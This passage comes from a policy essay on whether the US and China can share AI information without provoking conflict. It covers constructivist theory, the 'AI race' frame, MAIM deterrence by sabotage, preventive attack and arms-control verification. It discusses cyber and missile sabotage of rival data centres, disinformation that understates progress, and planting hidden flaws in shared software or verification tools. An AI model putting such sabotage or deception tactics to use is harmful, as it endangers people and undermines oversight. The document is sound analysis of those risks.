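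The American government adopted much of this thinking, which also reached Soviet scientists through international meetings. Soviet leaders did not accept it at once. When American officials urged limits on missile defence in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin could not see why anyone would object to defensive weapons. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences. In Adler's account, the treaty put into practice ideas worked out by a group of American experts whose factions disagreed on much else.

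The timing supports Adler, since the Soviet government rejected an argument, kept hearing it, and then signed a treaty based on it. But Moscow also had ordinary reasons to sign. By then it had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and it had an interest in stopping an American defence programme that might have been better than its own. To show that the ideas made the difference, a historian would need records of Soviet officials relying on them in private. One successful case also can't show how often such ideas fail to spread.

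The case also provides little evidence that the relationship changed. The two countries kept adding warheads, and relations were bad again by the end of the decade. It does suggest that enemies can come to share a theory of what endangers them both, and act on it, without trusting each other. A shared theory of the dangers of AI would be a modest but useful goal. The American experts' main contribution was an argument that Soviet scientists could check for themselves and that gave away no military secrets.

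Later cooperation between American and Russian nuclear experts is less encouraging. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of their joint programmes in the 1990s, reports that many showed promise but eventually faltered, often supposedly because of high politics and changing national interests. If that explanation is right, experts can help governments that want to cooperate but can do little to stop them from changing their minds.

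### Communities in which war is unthinkable

In the most hopeful constructivist outcome, states form a security community and stop considering war with each other. Adler and Barnett (1998), in *A Framework for the Study of Security Communities*, define peaceful change among such states as neither expecting organised violence nor preparing for it. Members still compete and quarrel. The United States and Canada, for example, have trade disputes, but neither side's negotiators worry about an invasion.

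Adler and Barnett describe how such a community could develop in three stages. First, something such as a new technology or a common threat gives states a reason to coordinate. Frequent dealings, shared organisations and shared ideas then begin to change how they see each other. Trust and a common identity develop last. Adler and Barnett do not expect the earliest contacts to produce trust, so the outcome of a first exchange of AI test results would be weak evidence for or against their theory.

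The United States and China seem unlikely to get far along this path soon. Adler and Barnett think that security communities often grow around a group of strong states that others want to join, as Eastern European countries wanted to join Western institutions after the Cold War. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to join the other's group. Scholars also tend to associate these communities with liberal democracy, although Adler and Barnett leave open whether other shared ideas might work. A common threat seems the most likely starting point, if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. But even a community can be violent, and Adler and Barnett mention that some groups are better described as "war communities".

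### The "AI race" as a frame

If shared ideas affect behaviour, calling AI development a race may change how it proceeds. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk was risky even if nobody was racing yet, because it could help start a race and discourage cooperation on safety.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beyond the AI Race*, applies this to the United States and China. If each side sees the other's progress as its own loss, officials read even precautions as hostile and proposals to cooperate as concessions. They may also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. Xiao therefore recommends small steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises about system failures, and talks to agree on terms. An American official who already sees China as an enemy might show the same problem by dismissing Xiao's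 argument as an attempt to slow the United States down.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It describes how proposals to control computing power were first meant to prevent misuse of AI in general and later focused on China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and Huawei and other Chinese companies worked to build their own supply chain. The essay warns that Beijing might even act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

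This history fits the constructivist account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of framing AI as a race. Chinese companies that had lost access to American chips would have needed their own whether or not anybody spoke of a race. So there is better evidence that the export controls sped up China's efforts than that the word "race" did. A constructivist could reply that Washington chose those controls because it already saw AI as a contest with China. The change of focus from misuse in general to China lends some support to this.

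Defenders of the "race" frame think it is accurate. If the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage and China is not going to stop, refusing to call it a race won't help the United States. The Cairo Review essay criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for warning in 2017 that a race with China could lead to safety disasters and later arguing that the United States should win it. But a person can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse.

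Companies and governments are plainly building AI as fast as they can, but that doesn't mean speed is in their interest. This dispute mixes up the two questions, which Katja Grace (2026) separates in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city gains nothing by finishing first if its horse contains soldiers.

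Grace's distinction limits what a change of language could achieve. Whether it pays to hurry depends partly on whether developers can control AI, and evidence that they can't could slow a race even between states that still disliked each other. But hostile states would need stronger evidence than friendly ones before they stopped. A state that thought its rival's victory would be as bad as an AI disaster might keep racing if it saw even a small chance of controlling AI and expected the rival to go ahead anyway.

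### Whether a friendly identity will last

Mearsheimer attacked constructivism and related theories in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95). He stressed that a state can never be entirely certain that others won't attack it, and he pressed his opponents to explain why one set of shared ideas replaces another. Dale Copeland develops the point about uncertainty in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000), a review of Wendt's book, and argues that Wendt neglects it. In *Constructivism and International Relations*, he especially emphasizes future intentions, which he thinks make trends in relative power so important. Even if China were truly friendly today, Americans could not know what its next leaders would want.

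Wendt replies that certainty is the wrong standard. He can't be certain that he will be safe walking to class, but he goes anyway. He argues that "possibility is not probability" and that society would break down if everyone acted on the worst possibility. States also have to judge what is likely, and they judge it from how others have behaved.

The preventive-war example from the realist argument can show how much doubt it takes to cause an attack. State A would get 0.4 from fighting now, and B will later have a 0.8 chance of winning a war. Suppose A thinks B might exploit its strength once it has pulled ahead, but will otherwise go on sharing the prize equally. As before, B can give A the whole prize in the present period, which is worth 0.05. If exploitation would leave A with a share of 0.3, A attacks only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 66%.

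| What A keeps if B exploits its strength | A's cost of war today | Chance of exploitation above which A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 26% |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 89% |

Wendt is right that the mere possibility of betrayal doesn't justify an attack in any of these cases. But Copeland's worry becomes more serious if a superintelligent AI would let B take everything, because A then attacks even if it thinks B will probably stay friendly. The last row shows that A is much less willing to attack when war would be very destructive, as it would be between nuclear powers. Information that improved A's opinion of B could matter a great deal, but mainly when A is close to one of these thresholds.

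Events after Gorbachev's reforms support Copeland. Moscow's change of outlook was real and helped end the Cold War, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again on a much larger scale in 2022. A constructivist might argue that the West did not reward Russia enough to complete the last stage, or that Russian domestic politics changed. Wendt deliberately left domestic politics out of his 1992 argument, and he admitted that his approach would be less useful if it mattered more than dealings between states. Either way, a Western government in 1990 could not have known how long the new relationship would last. Observers also could not have been sure at the start that France and Germany would remain friends for decades, as they have.

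### Telling changed identity from changed interest

Peace and cooperation alone don't show that a relationship has changed. Two states may avoid war because they fear each other's nuclear weapons, and they may exchange safety findings because the findings are useful to both. Adler and Barnett accept that theories that treat states' interests as fixed can explain the absence of war just as well as their own theory can.

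To tell the explanations apart, an observer has to see what happens when the original reason for cooperating disappears. Wendt proposed such a test in 1992. If Western European countries had cooperated only for benefits such as protection from the Soviet Union, their institutions should have weakened once conditions changed, but if four decades of cooperation had given them a common identity, the institutions should have survived. They did survive, and France and Germany did not start arming against each other. But American troops stayed in Europe and trade kept growing, so the countries still had ordinary reasons to cooperate. Finnemore and Wendt observe in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* that defenders of the older theories have kept their confidence in them. This may be partly because the defenders can usually find some remaining interest that would explain the cooperation.

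For AI, the best test of whether identities had changed would be a new opportunity to gain by cheating. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit training runs when their AI capabilities were about equal, and one of them then found a way to pull far ahead without risk of punishment. If it had kept to the limits only out of self-interest, it would now drop them. If it still kept to them, and the other did not prepare for war on learning of the discovery, that would be good evidence of change. Military plans would be better evidence than speeches, because a government that has stopped expecting an attack has little reason to pay for defences against one. An ambiguous accident would be a smaller test, but might come sooner. Governments that had begun to trust each other would ask what went wrong before putting their forces on alert.

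## Whether signs of a rival's progress would provoke an attack

A government that trusted its rival could ask about a sudden advance in the rival's AI. Washington and Beijing trust each other much less, and some strategists think that a threat of sabotage could stop them from racing to superintelligence. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

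### Deterrence by sabotage

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after its enemy strikes, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to wreck its rival's AI project before the project succeeds.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of deterrence, sets out the reasoning behind it step by step. The first state to control a superintelligence will probably dominate the others. Both great powers understand this, so they watch each other's AI development closely. If one sees the other making rapid progress towards superintelligence, it disables the project, perhaps with a cyberattack at first and with missiles if that fails. Each knows the other would do this, so neither tries to reach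 superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable by having rivals talk to each other, verify what they are told, and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney separates the claim that rivals will restrain each other by threatening sabotage from the claim that the world would be safer if they did.

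The case for the second claim depends largely on the risk of accidents. If the threat of sabotage makes both countries develop AI slowly, researchers have more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. But the threat might also lead to nuclear war. Delaney observes that people who expect disaster without a long pause could reasonably accept some danger of escalation, while people who mainly fear a nuclear winter would not.

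MAIM works only if each state can see enough of what the other is doing. A threat would not deter a rival that could finish its project in secret, and a government that can't tell a bid for superintelligence from a commercial service may sabotage the wrong one. Debs and Monteiro similarly argue that a nuclear build-up is easier to deter when others can see it. One option Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM is for American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that other states can see into their projects. Tolerating espionage in this way is close to sharing information, but it gives the victim little control over what the spies take.

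### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

An article in AI Frontiers expresses doubt that the United States and China could see each other's AI progress clearly enough, and describes two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. In a missed breakthrough, American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China could reach superintelligence unopposed.

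Chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because outsiders can't easily see better algorithms, which is partly why the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. The work is also spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Progress may come in jumps too quick for intelligence agencies to interpret, and a frightened government might then attack because it thought waiting was more dangerous. Its rival could anticipate this and attack first. AI Frontiers points out that spying can itself cause a crisis, because a spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can also steal its methods.

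Sharing information could reduce false alarms about a rival's projects, as an invented example shows. Suppose American intelligence watches 1,000 large Chinese computing projects, of which 20 are secret bids for superintelligence. A surge in chip purchases sets off an alarm for 18 of the 20, but also for 98 of the 980 ordinary projects. China then explains what its ordinary projects are for, which clears 78 of the 98. If the United States can't check these explanations, false ones also lead it to ignore six of the secret bids.

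| | No sharing | Sharing with checks | Sharing without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| Secret bids detected | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Secret bids missed | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 16% | 47% | 38% |

Sharing information about AI mainly reduces false alarms about a rival's progress. A government with an ordinary project has good reason to explain it, but a government secretly pursuing a breakthrough will give the same explanation. If the information isn't verified, sharing it can therefore lead governments to miss more breakthroughs, even though each alarm is more likely to be correct.

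Detecting more of the secret bids would lead to more attacks, as in Bas and Coe's model, unless it also discouraged states from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors are counting on that deterrent effect.

Sharing information would help less with sudden jumps in AI capability. Monthly reports would come too late to warn of an advance that takes a few days, and the developers themselves may not see it coming. Sharing would also help little with dispersed laboratories if a government doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Rivals that shared more might spy less, but they would still want spies to check what they had been told.

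The threat of sabotage also changes the lies governments want to tell. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak state pretended to be strong to get a better deal. Under MAIM, a state close to superintelligence wants to look far behind, and AI Frontiers expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress. If Beijing said its best model was three months behind, Washington could suspect it of exaggerating its progress to gain respect or of hiding a project that was already ahead.

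### Red lines and targets

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after the proposal was published. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main objections. One is that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Another is that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

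Other critics stress that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear attack is a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as a basic condition of deterrence. Delaney describes how a state could exploit the lack of one by adding a little computing power at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

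In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats less dangerous. Delaney's review, which covers this reply, also gives reasons to think vague red lines can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get a jet shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew none would. A state could also start with small attacks to show where its red line was.

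These are reasonable answers about deterrence, but they make sharing more dangerous. If neither side has said what it would find intolerable, a government can't know which news would provoke an attack. Suppose it reports that AI systems now do most of its AI research. The rival might take this as an ordinary update, or as the start of the process that leads to superintelligence. The two governments would probably need to discuss their red lines before they exchanged much information about capabilities.

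The disagreement over targets is harder to settle. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. Both could be right if the largest training runs take place at a few sites but companies could move the work elsewhere. States are willing to bomb data centres in some circumstances. Iran struck Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

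Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes events. They also imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find the logic of MAIM plausible and still see a substantial chance that it fails dangerously.

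### What would make leaders attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same findings.

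Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework. They are the kind of power shift that leaders expect, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A simple rule can show how these might combine. Suppose a government attacks when

p × v × s × L > c,

where p is the chance that an alarm about a rival's project is right, v is the chance that the rival would exploit its new power, s is the chance that an attack would work, L is what the government would lose to an exploitative rival, and c is the cost of attacking. If v and s are both 0.5, L is 100 and c is 5, the government attacks when an alarm is more than 20% likely to be right. The table changes one belief at a time and applies the rule to the alarms in the earlier example, which were right 16% of the time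 without sharing and 47% of the time with checked sharing.

| What leaders believe | How likely an alarm must be to be right | Without sharing | With checked sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting beliefs | 20% | Wait | Attack |
| The power shift would cost them 25, not 100 | 80% | Wait | Wait |
| An attack has a 20% chance of working, not 50% | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| An attack would cost them 20, not 5 | 80% | Wait | Wait |
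| The rival is certain to exploit its power | 10% | Attack | Attack |

With the starting beliefs, checked sharing leads to attacks, because the government can no longer dismiss an alarm as probably false. But if the government is convinced that the rival would exploit its power, it attacks after every alarm. Sharing then helps by making alarms rarer, which cuts the chance that a given project provokes an attack from about 12% to 4%. In the remaining rows, sharing doesn't change whether the government attacks.

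The RAND research finds that the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the changes will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Mueller assumes that countries would need more than a few years after AGI arrived to adopt it widely. James Fearon, in the same collection, notes that even a brilliant design for drone swarms requires factories and many decisions about how to use the swarms. A government might therefore reassure a rival more by showing how slowly its armed forces were adopting AI than by sharing test scores, though few generals would want to reveal slow adoption.

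Clark reports RAND's advice to spread data centres out, harden them and build spare ones, so that an attack would achieve less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centred on resilience, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres that a rival can disable. Resilience would make it safer to let a rival know about progress, because the rival could do less to stop it. However, it would also let a reckless developer ignore foreign threats, so it might lower the risk of conflict but leave the risk of accidents higher than a working MAIM would.

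American and Chinese nuclear weapons make a large missile strike on either country's data centres extremely risky. Mueller thinks smaller attacks are harder to deter, because an attacker may hope that nobody will identify it. A threat to respond in kind may not help much either, because a state that is losing the race could willingly accept damage to its own AI industry in return for damage to its rival's better one. Alarming news about a rival's progress therefore seems more likely to lead to covert sabotage than to open war, but sabotage subtle enough to deny may not delay a project for long.

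Leaders have less reason to attack if they think a stronger rival would leave them alone. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules forbidding its AI models to help it overthrow foreign governments and requiring them to block attempts to build models without this safeguard. The United States might not want to accept such strict limits, and China would need a way to confirm that the rules were in every model that mattered. But Delaney also points out that even a dominant United States might decide that crushing China was not worth it.

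The finding about monopolies affects which side has more to fear from disclosure. MAIM mainly concerns a follower that attacks the leader. But a leader that already had AGI might expect its attacks to work better and might worry less about retaliation. A follower that told such a leader it was three months behind would reveal how soon the leader's monopoly would end. Before either state had AGI, news of the same gap might have reassured the follower that it didn't need to attack.

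Clark argues that the officials who believe AGI will transform the world are the most likely to consider attacking a rival to control it. This is awkward for people who advise governments, most of whom would say that officials should understand how powerful AI may become. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor solution, since they could learn the same thing suddenly during a crisis. It would be better to tell them about the limits of AI's power as well, if those limits are real.

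### Nuclear weapons and mistaken beliefs

Fearon argues that AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would need to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A superintelligence might produce a better plan, but it would have no real test data for estimating its chance of success.

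The defender could also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks and choosing between plans at random. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't make an attacker safe, because the defender could smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities.

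Fearon compares this with North Korea's position. Its economy is tiny beside that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He likens conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such a crisis, how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its strength. A China without AGI could still outbid the United States on something vital to China. In the example above, leaders who believed Fearon would expect to lose much less from a rival's success, so they would wait even after a fairly reliable alarm.

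However, Fearon's argument leaves some dangers in place. AGI could make existing nuclear forces less secure until their owners adapted, and new arms races might follow. He thinks a planned first strike would still be unlikely, but that each side's fear of the other striking first could be dangerous during a crisis. He also accepts that AGI might help a state seize territory its opponent did not consider vital, and that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds. He makes a much stronger case that the first state with AGI could not conquer a nuclear power than that the transition to AGI could not cause a war.

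Even a correct analysis might not prevent an attack. Mueller argues that war over AI requires leaders to have a motive to fight and deterrence to fail, and both depend on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might attack even if Fearon could show that they were wrong. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

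Chinese leaders may not hold this belief, though. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, to steal what they can of the research and then to put the technology to better use. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. News of American progress might not alarm these skeptics. But if further progress proved them wrong, they could change their minds suddenly, with little time to consider alternatives to sabotage.

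Sharing test results would do little to correct a mistaken belief about nuclear weapons, because a model's scores do not show whether it could find every submarine. The two governments could instead compare arguments about why a disarming strike would fail. Each side could check much of the reasoning for itself, as with the arms-control ideas that reached Moscow in the 1960s, and neither would have to reveal where its weapons were.

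Mueller also advises the United States not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. But AI companies have a strong incentive to make bold claims to attract investment, and they influence what people believe about AGI more than the government does. Chinese leaders would weigh those claims against any official US statement that AGI would not upset the nuclear balance.

Mueller recognises that reassurance and protection can conflict. A state that leaves its data centres exposed to prove it has no hostile plans also makes an attack on them more likely to succeed, which weakens deterrence somewhat. He therefore favours measures that do little harm to either aim, such as getting better at identifying who was behind a cyberattack. This would discourage covert sabotage and make a government less likely to blame its rival for a fault in its own systems.

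### What players did in simulated crises

No government has had to decide what to do about proof that a rival is close to superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to act out such crises. In an early example, Intelligence Rising, players took the parts of states and AI companies, including the United States, China, Alphabet and Baidu. In 2024, its facilitators drew on 43 games played over four years to conclude that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These conclusions came from the facilitators' own experience of the games and may partly reflect the game's rules about how AI develops.

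RAND has since run a larger programme, Infinite Potential. Girven reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, which implies about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the subject of information sharing. Players advised the US president after American intelligence reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

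Many players responded to the news by trying to speed up American development. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and some wanted to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first state with AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

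This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs, since players in the same scenario made different recommendations depending on what they thought AGI would do. It also fits Root's formal model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), where adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Telling a rival about those dangers might therefore do more for peace than telling it about capabilities, if the rival believed the warning.

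Players also doubted China's 12-month timetable and the American company's announcement, and wanted the government to become better at understanding AI at home and abroad. If officials in Washington can't tell whether an American company has built AGI, they can't give Beijing a reliable answer either. Most theories overlook this limit on sharing because they treat a state as a single actor that knows its own strength.

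The exercises are better at revealing which questions trouble decision-makers than at predicting what a government would do. A player who recommends a risky policy in a two-hour session doesn't have to live with the consequences, as a real president would. The number of sessions is also small. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on just four sessions of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. Players advising an American president also can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to the same news about the United States.

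More importantly for the question of sharing, every group in Two Moonshots received the alarming report, so there is no way to tell how they would have acted without it. The report also came from American spies, and players might have responded differently if Beijing had announced the programme itself. RAND could test this by running both versions with similar groups and adding a third in which China also offered to let foreign experts examine its safety tests.

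## Whether rivals can share believable information without giving away too much

China could announce that its AI safety tests had gone well, or it could invite foreign experts to repeat them. Washington would learn more from the invitation, because a government with bad results would be reluctant to offer it. A disclosure is believable only if lying would seriously harm the government making it or be easy to catch. Checking seems the better route for AI, since signals that are believable because they put the sender at risk, such as mobilising troops, can themselves lead to war. But the details that let a rival check a claim about an AI system can also help the rival copy or attack the system.

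### Why proof exposes secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to be confident that the other is complying, but not so much that either becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions.

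Suppose China has stopped all its large training runs and wants to prove it. It has 100 large data centres, and American inspectors will visit some of them, chosen at random. If one centre were secretly training a model, inspectors who visited 60 would have a 60% chance of finding it, and the American government won't slow its own work unless the chance is at least that high. Chinese generals think that visits to more than 40 would show the Americans enough about power supplies, layouts and guards to cripple China's AI industry. No number of visits would satisfy both governments, even if both would gain from a deal.

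If the two countries trusted each other less, the United States would want more visits and China would allow fewer. The trade-off is therefore worst for the rivals that most need an agreement. Better instruments could help. For example, China might let inspectors install a sealed meter in all 100 centres if it recorded only how hard the chips were working.

### The arms control "dead zone"

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to know what it is for. AI is also spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces, so examining a system that closely reveals much more than its purpose.

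Other technologies tend to have only one of these problems. Ships are used for both trade and war, but analysts can usually tell a destroyer from a container ship in a satellite photograph. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are harder to tell apart, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. But nuclear programmes occupy only a few special sites, so inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. They think inspectors of an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it.

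They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so it could look just like a cargo vessel. Militaries could convert civilian systems quickly, as armies did with commercial drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Vaynman and Volpe's remedy is to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, and the space rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had done it for that reason. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to create such differences deliberately. Its members would put digital watermarks in military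 AI systems, run them on separate hardware and audit one another. Outsiders would have to adopt the same rules to buy the members' military AI.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI firms might likewise fear losing government customers.

A watermark would let an honest state show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off. Catching that state would take audits of unmarked systems, which would require the intrusive access that the proposal was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would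 survive AGI, the second condition may hold, but governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive would not believe that it holds.

The dead zone is also less of an obstacle to some agreements than to others. A ban on AI in certain weapons requires inspectors to separate military from civilian uses, whereas a limit on the size of all training runs would only require them to measure how much computing each run used. Inspectors could still learn too much while taking those measurements, and a limit on civilian AI would cost both economies more.

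### What rivals can share most safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, is about finding cooperation that gives away little. They consider four risks: joint work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge that verification research and writing common protocols are less risky than shared infrastructure or joint work on testing.

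Verification can let rivals share believable information without giving away much, because it can be limited to confirming a claim that both sides already know about. Checking whether a model was trained on a declared dataset, for example, reveals only whether the declaration was true, while asking what data went into the model may reveal something new. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, set similar limits on what could be learned. It permitted only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. However, a rival that helps design an instrument for checking AI might build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

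Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what everybody already knows, which also limits how much a rival can learn from them. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits to later research, so their ranking identifies the least dangerous areas for cooperation but not those that would do most for peace.

Some sharing during the Cold War was both safe and useful. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on this case, say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental nuclear war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

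Soviet engineers also didn't have to trust the American lock designs, because they could study them and build their own locks. But sharing the designs did not prove that the United States had fitted locks to its own weapons. Similarly, a rival can test an AI safety method for itself but still won't know whether the sender uses it. Safety methods that also make a model more useful are less suitable for sharing than the locks were, because they could improve the rival's models too.

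| What a state shares | How a rival could check it | What else it may reveal | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Inspectors or meters at data centres | Types of chip, security systems, the scale of a project | High if it gives sites and layouts, low if it gives only totals |
| Test results | Repeating the tests on the same model | Test methods, and ways of getting more out of a model | High for cyberattack and weapons tests, low for tests of bias |
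| Safety methods | Trying them on its own models | Techniques that also improve performance | Usually low, unless the method shows how to defeat the sender's safeguards |
| Incident reports | Comparing them with effects it can see for itself | Which systems fail, and how | High until the sender has repaired the fault |

Test results are better evidence of strength than of weakness. A weak model can't score well on hard problems unless it saw the answers in training, but a strong model's owner can easily make it score badly. So if a state threatened with sabotage reports low scores to look harmless, its rival has little reason to believe them.

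Compute use is harder to fake at a site with a meter, but the meter doesn't measure use at undeclared sites. A rival checking a pause in training would need to know the total across the whole country, so it would want to compare the number of declared chips with its own estimates of how many the country had made or bought.

An admission of failure is fairly believable, since states seldom gain by inventing embarrassing accidents. It is less believable when an AI system has damaged the other country, because a government that had ordered an attack might also call it a malfunction. A notice sent before the damage became visible would be more convincing than one sent afterwards. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident and how serious it must be to report, or one side might take the other's silence about a minor fault as concealment. Bucknall and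 colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on such standards.

### Warnings that look like tactics

A government that has evidence of a new danger will also find it harder to convince its rival, because it would benefit if the rival slowed down out of fear. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The laboratories can get stuck waiting for too high a level of risk before they act, because acting would mean losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then doesn't lead them to act together.

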